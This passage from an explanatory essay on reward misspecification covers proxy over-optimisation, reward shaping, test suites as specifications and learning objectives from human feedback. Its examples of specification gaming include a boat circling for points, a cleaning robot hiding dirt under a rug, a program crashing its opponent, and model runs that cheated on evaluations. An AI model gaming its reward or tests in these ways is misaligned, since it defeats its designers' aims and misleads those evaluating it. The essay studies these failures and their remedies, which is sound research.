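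Such bounds are of little use when a proxy is accurate in ordinary situations but wildly wrong in rare ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that many realistic proxies are like this. They define hacking relative to a base policy, a known way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

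In one example, a few automated cars help regulate traffic among human drivers on a simulated highway. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the automated cars are trained to maximise average speed, they learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

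This definition excludes the climate-change case, because the robot would do better than the base policy. But whether behavior counts as reward hacking now depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy is idling, a dust robot that ends up cleaning carelessly has not hacked its reward, since 8 is more than 0. If the base policy is proper cleaning, the same robot has hacked its reward. An agent can also beat a poor base policy and still fall far short of what its designers want.

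### How a proxy helps at first and then harms

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy harder. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random ones, and drew random pairs of reward functions for each. One function in each pair served as the true reward, and blends of the two served as proxies at various distances from it. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, but it suggests that the pattern can appear without any unusual loophole.

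Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between $x$ hours of dusting and $y$ hours of mopping. The proxy is $2x + y$, and the aim is $x + 2y$. Starting from no work, the steepest way to increase the proxy is to add two hours of dusting for every hour of mopping, which also increases the aim. The hours run out at about 6.7 of dusting and 3.3 of mopping, with the proxy at 16.7 and the aim at 13.3. The robot can now increase the proxy only by replacing mopping with dusting. It ends up dusting for all ten hours, which raises the proxy to 20 but lowers the aim to 10.

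The possible visit counts in any finite environment form a many-sided solid, and the ten-hour limit is one of its sides. When training reaches a side, it has to continue along that side, and a direction that still raises the proxy score may make the result worse by the standard of what is actually wanted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a case where people value several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the proxy includes only some of them. Suppose a budget of 10 is split between attributes $a$ and $b$, and the true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so that each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. An agent told to maximise $\sqrt{a}$ spends the whole budget on $a$, which gives a true value of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, while an even split gives $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. If the agent starts from $a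 = 1$ and $b = 9$ and gradually shifts the budget to $a$, the true value first rises from 4 to 4.47 and then falls to 3.16, so a designer who checked only the early results would have good reason to trust the proxy.

In this model, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such a final state need not be bad. In the square-root example, $b$ can't go below zero, which limits the loss. They also give conditions under which the final value can be arbitrarily low. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition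 typically holds because each attribute has diminishing returns relative to the resources it requires.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but users have limited attention. Whichever two of these four attributes the proxy includes, total value eventually falls below its starting level. The result depends on the attributes competing for the same resources. If better engagement also improved community well-being without using more resources, leaving well-being out might do little damage.

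Employers have long faced a version of this problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares reward design to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe.

### Selecting on a noisy score

A proxy can also mislead because it is noisy, even if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a score $U$ is the sum of a true value $V$ and an independent error $X$, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average true value of an item with score $u$ is then

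$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

An item that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, because value and error vary equally and so each accounts for half of a high score. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, value would account for only a fifth of the score, and the average would fall to 0.8. In both cases the top-scoring item tends to be worth less than its score, but choosing higher scores still gives better items on average.

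Selecting for higher scores can stop raising the average true value when large errors are more common. Suppose the score is usually exact, but a fault in the scorer adds 10 points to one item in 10,000. Items that score above 2 have an average true value of about 2.4, because nearly all of them are scored correctly. Among items that score above 5, wrongly scored items outnumber correctly scored ones by about 350 to 1, because true values above 5 are so rare. The average true value above this cutoff is about 0.015, so stricter selection removes almost all the benefit.

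Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. No score is then high enough to rule out error. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected items falls back to that of a randomly picked item as the threshold rises. If the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of true value, so neither result transfers directly to a trained system.

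### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to stop optimising before the true return falls. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop, which requires the designer to know roughly how far the proxy's direction may be from that of the true reward. The agent stops once going further could lower the return on some reward function within that range. In the dusting and mopping example, it would stop when the ten hours run out, with the aim at its peak of 13.3. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have needlessly given up 3.3 points. A more cautious designer allows for a wider range of true rewards, so the agent may stop earlier and give up more.

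Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the proxy while the agent works. When $a = 1$ and $b = 9$, a little more of $a$ is worth about three times as much as a little more of $b$, so people put $a$ in the proxy. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, a little more of either is worth about the same, so people stop the agent. This procedure reliably improves the outcome only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. If the agent might destroy a lot of $b$ for a tiny gain in $a$, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off at once. People also have to keep track of $b$, which they may have omitted because they couldn't measure it.

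To limit over-optimisation, designers who train language models on human judgements usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the trained model moves away from the starting one. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 1,000. A trained model that gives that answer once in a hundred times gains about 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, no model with that divergence could raise the average by more than about 0.4.

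Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random and generated texts and a search for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, which is some reassurance about those models but not about future ones. Training also might not find the policies that their theorem describes. Designers can rule out this failure by capping the reward, but the cap also removes any incentive to improve beyond it.

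Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches, as well as in the actions it takes. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the change with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, between the two policies' visit frequencies. If the new policy does each of the things it does five times as often as the base policy, $\chi^2$ is 4; at ten times as often, it is 9.

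They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the improvements in the two rewards, in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $r$ be the correlation between the rewards under that policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.8$, a proxy improvement of 1.5 at $\chi^2 = 4$ guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. A larger proxy improvement of 1.8 at $\chi^2 = 9$ guarantees only that the true reward does not fall, because the policy has moved further from the behaviour on which the correlation was measured.

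Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in several simulations. The table gives the true reward in three of them. Less negative rewards are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
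| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalties prevented the collapse in all three simulations. In the traffic and glucose simulations, they also kept about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic simulation, where the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits some political costs, they kept only about a fifth. These results use the type and strength of penalty that scored best on the true reward, which a designer outside a simulation would not have. The bound also requires the new policy to do only things that the base policy sometimes does, so it offers no guarantee for new behaviour, even if that behaviour would be a great improvement.

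## Writing rewards and tests by hand

Most people who write a reward function start with a guess, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, adjust the numbers and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward this way.

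In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how it does so. A delivery robot might receive 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for everything else. Such a reward is sparse, so designers often add rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto depart from their own advice in one example by adding a bonus to encourage exploration.

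### Paying for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling over will almost never reach a distant goal by luck, so it helps to reward the agent for getting closer. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm did this without penalizing the agent for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

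Suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal, moves one metre per step, and earns 1 for each metre closer and 0 for each metre further away. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, riding straight to the goal returns about 9.6, while riding one metre forward and one metre back forever returns about 50. Knox's grid, where an agent could step back and forth for unlimited reward, had the same fault.

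The natural repair is to take back on the way out what the agent earned on the way in. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of this repair. The designer picks a potential, a function $\phi$ that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

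$$F = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Over a ride of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}F_{T-1} = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot change $\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where it starts. The other term vanishes if the ride goes on for ever, and it is zero if the designer gives a potential of zero to every state in which a ride can end.

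In the bicycle example, the first metre forward now earns $0.99 \times (-9) + 10 = 1.09$, and the metre back earns $0.99 \times (-10) + 9 = -0.90$. Each lap still earns a small net reward, but a lifetime of laps adds up to exactly 10, as does the straight ride to the goal, so only the ordinary reward can favour one over the other. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, can change which policy is best in some environment. A designer who uses another kind therefore needs to know something about the environment that makes it safe. Knox cautions that people often overlook the guarantee's assumptions, including that the agent keeps a separate value for each state, which large neural networks do not.

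Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the ordinary reward, even if that reward is itself a mistake. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat race in which the ordinary reward was the problem. Players of the game CoastRunners are supposed to finish a race, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. The points were the whole reward, so there was no separate shaping reward to rewrite as a difference in potential.

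*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows the limit in a controlled test. A cleaning robot on a 5-by-5 grid can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward comes from a sensor that cannot distinguish the two. Osei added potential-based shaping to guide the robot towards the dirt and the bin. After 500 training runs, the robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 but had delivered no dirt. A penalty for hiding dirt, or for ending a run with dirt still on board, raised deliveries to two out of four. To write that penalty, Osei had to know about both behaviours in advance, and the training also included demonstrations of proper cleaning on the one layout Osei tested.

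### What published driving rewards pay for

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaping. The shaping rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes, which good drivers do most of the time. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself or gave a reason to think the shaping was safe. One of the eight did report that shaping kept its cars in the middle of the track when a better line was available.

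Most of these rewards also handle risk badly. Only two of the nine that Knox and colleagues could test ranked staying parked above crashing halfway. For those two, it is possible to calculate how often a car can crash before the reward function ranks it below a car that stays parked. In an illustration with numbers Knox uses in teaching, a successful drive returns 10, a crash returns −50 and staying parked returns 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same average return when five drives in six succeed, because five successes offset one crash. If a full drive is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

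Knox and colleagues compared such figures with American accident statistics. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still count as acceptable. These were research systems, and one of the papers concerned a racing game, so the figures don't describe cars on public roads.

One argument for leniency is that a large penalty for crashing can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move, which stops it from improving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. The small penalty is then only a temporary aid to learning, and the final one reflects what the designers want. The discount factor can also weaken a penalty. Driving agents often act every tenth of a second, and Knox calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$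 a reward keeps 10% of its weight after 23 seconds and 1% after 46. Even a large penalty for a crash a minute away would therefore hardly affect what the car does now.

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that trial and error explains this, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. All eight teams that described their design process to the researchers had worked this way. Trial and error catches faults that a designer can see during testing, but it is much less effective against faults that appear only on another road or after longer training.

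### Thirty designers and a small grid

Booth and colleagues tested reward designers by giving 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, one hour to train an agent on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They received $40, and those who trained the ten best agents received $10 more.

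Every algorithm available to participants could learn from a reward of 1 when the agent was fed and 0 when it was hungry, which directly expressed the aim. Even so, 97% of participants shaped the reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% submitted a reward whose best policy also achieved the best possible result on the original aim, compared with 47% when food and water were in opposite corners.

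The most common mistake was to treat the reward as a grade for each situation. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, so it should earn 1, and that being hungry and thirsty was worst, so it should earn −1. Being hungry but not thirsty seemed fairly good and got 0.3, while being fed but thirsty got −0.35. These numbers are a sensible ranking of single moments, but they make never leaving the water the best policy. An agent that stays there and drinks collects 0.3 at every step, while one that goes for food risks becoming thirsty and receiving negative rewards until it returns. In all, 83% of the participants talked about rewards as grades for situations, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One who did warned that a positive reward at the water would keep the agent there, but then submitted a reward with that fault.

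Booth and colleagues also found that designers fit their rewards to the learning algorithm they are using. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked on the easier layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that did much better than the one they submitted under at least one of three standard algorithms. Under one of these, DDQN, a rejected reward scored about 138,000, while the one the participant submitted scored about 1,000.

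A larger computer experiment supports this. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents achieved the aim. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A reward function that looks good after some tuning may therefore owe its success to the learning algorithm. These results all come from a single toy task, and 18 of the 30 designers had the smaller of two grids. Still, people seem unlikely to make fewer such mistakes with a car, where there are more than four numbers to choose and nobody can compute the best policy to check them.

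### Means rewarded as ends

Drinking matters in this task only because it lets the agent eat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a reward function treats such a means as valuable in itself. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example from chess, where a player protects the queen because it helps to win, and a reward based only on wins and losses gives the queen no value of its own.

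A small reward for a useful step can do substantial harm, even when it is meant to encourage the agent to work as a person would. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with zero reward. From there it sometimes reaches a means state, which gives a reward of −1. From the means it can move on to the end state, which gives a large reward, and then return to the common state. It can also stay at the means indefinitely.

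Suppose the end gives a reward of 100 and the agent waits 98 steps in the common state on average. A full round takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Now suppose the designer mistakenly rewards the means with 5 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a full round earns 1.05 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any proxy reward for the means above about 1.01, roughly 1% of the end's reward, has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that even if a proxy only slightly mixes each state's usefulness for later reward into its true reward, this failure occurs when the end's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

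The error does so much harm because the agent can reach the rewarding state only rarely and can remain as long as it likes in a state that is useful but unrewarding. Marklund and colleagues say that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of blending is probably too strict for real settings. But Van Roy describes an experiment in which something very similar happened. An agent learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward model trained on people's choices between clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent got to the top of the ladder and stalled.

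Potential-based shaping avoids the trap because it rewards changes of state. An agent that reaches the top of the ladder receives a reward for its progress but nothing more for staying there. With discounting, it receives a small penalty for staying wherever the potential is positive. Designers can safely reward a means this way, as long as they keep that reward separate from the reward for the end.

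### When another reward serves the aim better

Paying for a means can also help. Booth and colleagues borrowed their grid from Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who in 2009 asked which reward function a designer should give to a particular agent. Researchers call this the optimal reward problem. Let $M(\tau)$ be the score of a course of behaviour $\tau$ on the designer's aim. The best reward function is then

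$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; E\bigl[M(\tau)\bigr]$$

where $\tau$ is the behaviour of an agent that learns from $r$. If the agent could find the best policy for any reward, the designer could do no better than to reward the aim itself. Real agents have limited time and experience, and for them a different reward may lead to a higher score on the aim.

The best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for a never-ending version of the grid task differed from the aim. The table compares both with the failed reward from Booth and colleagues' study and the rewards that did best in their computer experiment at two discount factors.

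| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed but thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singh, Lewis and Barto's best | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The participant's failed reward | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Best with $\gamma = 0.99$ | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best with $\gamma = 0.5$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Singh, Lewis and Barto's reward function gives a hungry agent slightly more reward when it is not thirsty, so it can learn that drinking is useful before it has ever eaten. But a hungry agent that stays at the water still loses 0.01 per step, so it has an incentive to go and eat. The failed reward function also favoured drinking, but it rewarded being hungry without being thirsty so highly that the agent could settle for that state. Rewarding a means to an end is also less risky in the grid because the agent, unlike the one in Marklund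 and colleagues' example, can eat repeatedly once it reaches the food.

Booth and colleagues' results suggest that such a reward suits a particular learner more than it suits the task. Their best reward at $\gamma = 0.99$ was the aim multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05, which ranks every policy as the aim does because every run lasts 200 steps. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the best reward was different. For two of the four algorithms in a smaller comparison, the best reward was the aim itself. Designers who find a better reward for a limited agent would therefore be wise to check it again when they change the algorithm or train for longer, which they can do only if they have kept a separate measure of the aim. In the grid, counting the steps without hunger is enough, but a car's designers would have to write the measure too.

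### Starting from objectives

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure to replace the guesswork. The designer lists everything the task should achieve and asks why each item matters. "Avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each of these objectives, such as dollars and seconds, and picks a set of measurements to reward that is easy to obtain. Finally, to set the weights, a person compares pairs of hypothetical outcomes, and each answer rules out part of the remaining range. With only time and cost, the designer might ask whether saving ten minutes is worth $5, then $2.50 or $7.50 depending on the answer. Ten such answers narrow the range about a thousandfold.

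Asking why each item matters directly addresses the mistake of rewarding means as ends, and the comparisons make people think about whole trips, which Booth and colleagues' participants rarely did. The middle of the procedure is less convincing because it can return means to the reward after the designer has removed them. To reduce measurement, Shi and Knox let a designer leave out an outcome if the reward already covers all of its causes. For example, if speed and following distance were the only listed causes of collisions, the reward could measure those two and omit collisions. This is harmless if the causes fully determine the outcome, but a car can crash at a moderate speed and a proper distance.

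The weights also have limits. Because the reward is a weighted sum, it cannot express a strict priority or a floor on safety. Each answer permanently removes part of the range of weights, so one careless answer can rule out the right ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a written reward agrees with a person's preferences, and warns of a similar weakness. The measure can mislead the designer if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. Even so, the procedure gives designers a written list of objectives to argue about, which most of the driving papers did not provide.

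### Tests as specifications

For software, people often write tests instead of a formula. A test suite can accept a bad program, but it can also reject a good one. Suppose the task is to write a function that reports an error when a date is invalid, and the test requires one exact error message that isn't in the task description. A correct program with different wording fails because the test is narrower than the task.

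In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that run tests on a model's repairs to real software. It found tests in both that reject correct solutions. A model can therefore lose points for a repair that a programmer would accept, or gain them by guessing an unstated detail.

Test results can also depend heavily on what evaluators count as doing the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours, if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, to over 270 hours if they count as successes.

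The audits and the METR estimate concern evaluations of finished models, so they are not evidence of what a faulty test does to a model in training. But people write tests for training in much the same way, and probably inspect each one less closely because they need so many. If a test with the error-message fault served as a reward, every correct program with other wording would earn 0, the same as a program that does nothing. Training would then favour guessing the tester's wording. If cheated runs earned 1, training would reinforce the cheating. The theorems on hackable rewards allow for such outcomes in principle, and these cases suggest that careful people have already used tests with the gaps that make them possible.

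### Faults in the score and faults in the environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including 16 newly documented ones told first-hand by the researchers. It separates systems that game the training signal from systems that break the constraints of their environment. The boat that circled in the lagoon gamed the signal, since it followed the game's rules but the points were a poor measure of racing. The tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing its opponent's software broke a constraint. Rewarding a win was right, but the designers had assumed that players could win only by playing the game.

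The two faults need different repairs. A designer can address the boat's behavior by rewarding something closer to finishing the race. In the tic-tac-toe case, someone has to stop one player's moves from crashing the other's software, because a better definition of winning would not help. Test suites can have either fault. A suite with too few cases is a poor score, and letting the model edit the suite leaves a hole in the environment, however good the cases are. Most of the reward design studies described above cover only the score, so a designer could pass all of Knox and colleagues' checks and still leave such a hole.

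The catalogue can't show how often either fault occurs, because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising accounts. It also includes successes from the same kind of search. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line in a situation where players learn to use only the third or fourth. Some experts thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. Someone still needs to read a strange repair that passes a test suite, whereas a strange Go move that wins is a good move because the game has exact rules and an exact definition of winning.

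## Learning the objective from people

The designers of the driving rewards had to put numbers on behaviour they could recognise but not easily measure. Alternatively, people can demonstrate what they want or judge attempts at it, and a program can infer the reward from those demonstrations or judgements.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The backflip experiment that Rudner and Toner describe comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The clips last one or two seconds, and the person can also call them equal or decline to compare them. A program keeps refitting the reward model while the agent trains on it, so the person keeps seeing new behaviour.

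To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or about 0.88. The loss is $-\ln 0.88$, about 0.13, if the person picks clip 1, and about 2.13 if they pick clip 2. In the second case, training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 101 would also give 0.88.

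People sometimes press the wrong button. If the predicted total rewards of the two options were 10 apart, one such mistake could produce a loss of about 10 and distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Either choice then has a probability of at least 5%, so no single answer can produce a loss above about 3.

Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in a set of simulated robot tasks. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which shaped the reward without requiring them to write a formula.

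The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Those comparisons covered only early play and gave the reward model little information about behaviour the agent discovered later.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

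Inverse reinforcement learning uses what people do instead of their verdicts on what an agent does. The program considers several candidate reward functions and works out how likely the person's behaviour would be under each one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, write a common assumption about behaviour as

$$P(a \mid s, r) \propto e^{Q_r(s,a)/\tau}$$

Here $Q_r(s,a)$ is the return, under reward $r$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\tau$ sets how erratic the person is. People usually choose good actions under this assumption, and their mistakes are mostly cheap ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function:

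$$P(r \mid s, a) \propto P(a \mid s, r)\,P(r)$$

Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on some grass. Suppose the odds are even at first. A person who may use the grass walks on it half the time and on the pavement half the time, while a person who may not always takes the pavement. The robot sees someone take the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to

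$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and a second walk on the pavement would lower it to 1/5.

Learning from demonstrations requires people who can do the task reasonably well. Christiano and colleagues had people compare examples of behavior instead, partly because people can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike theirs, although they can tell when it has moved well.

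### The written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a piece of human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended aim. Let $\tilde r$ be the written reward, $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind, and $r^*$ the true reward. Then

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M)\,P(r^*)$$

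"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function $\tilde r$ if the behaviour it produces in the training environment $\tilde M$ earns a high true reward. The written reward is therefore informative only about situations in $\tilde M$.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. Her maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think about it, but the robot later encounters some. Suppose her formula happens to give lava a reward of 0, and the robot initially considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the true reward for a lava tile. On maps without lava, each route earns the same return under all three. Alice would therefore have been equally likely to write her formula whichever was true, so the 0 gives the robot no evidence about lava's true reward, and the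 three possibilities remain equally likely.

Suppose the reward is 20 for reaching the target and −1 for each step. One route takes four steps and crosses one lava tile, and another takes eight steps and avoids it.

| True reward for lava | Return through the lava | Return around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 26 | 12 |

A robot that takes the formula literally goes through the lava. A robot that averages over the three possibilities does too, because the average return through the lava is also 16, so uncertainty alone is not enough to make the robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot compare the worst cases, which are 6 through the lava and 12 around it, and the robot goes around.

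"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots in simulated grids. Some robots treated the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and avoided risk where that was uncertain. They ran into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even without a sensor that identified lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every tile as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

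If the unfamiliar tile were worth +10, the robot's caution would lose it 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The method also requires a candidate reward close to the true one, and its model of the designer does not account for systematic mistakes. This omission is serious because most of the designers in Booth and colleagues' study made the same mistake, grading situations one at a time.

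Asking Alice would often be better than avoiding everything new. If asking deducts 1 point and she answers truthfully, the robot goes around the lava and scores 12 when lava is worth −10, and otherwise goes through it and scores 16 or 26. The average is 18, or 17 after the deduction, which is more than the 16 it can expect without asking.

In assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot therefore has an incentive to learn what the person wants, and the person has an incentive to act in ways that reveal it. The robot can treat a demonstration, an answer or a written reward function as evidence of what the person wants.

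### A wrong model of the teacher

A person who knows that a robot is learning may walk on the grass on purpose to show that it is allowed. If the robot's program assumes such teaching, then after a walk on the pavement it assigns a probability of 0 to grass being allowed, instead of the 1/3 it would assign if it assumed an ordinary walk. But if the person was just out for a walk, the robot has become certain on weak evidence. If the person is teaching and the program assumes an ordinary walk, the robot is only less certain than it could be.

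Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the person and the robot have the same payoff, a robot that mistakenly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that mistakenly assumes the person isn't. Their proof assumes that the robot responds optimally to its model of the person, and that teaching helps a robot that doesn't expect it.

They also tested both models on data from 60 people who moved through small grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their moves and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. Even for these participants, a program using the teaching model identified the safe colours slightly less often than one using the ordinary model, though the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the teaching model fitted only 70% of them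 better than the ordinary model did.

A more accurate model of people's behaviour doesn't necessarily lead to better guesses about their objectives. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better leads to worse guesses. They warn against replacing the problem of specifying the objective with the equally hard problem of specifying how people behave.

### Behaviour does not fix preferences

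Even unlimited observation would leave a deeper problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the result, $p(R)$. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

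$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

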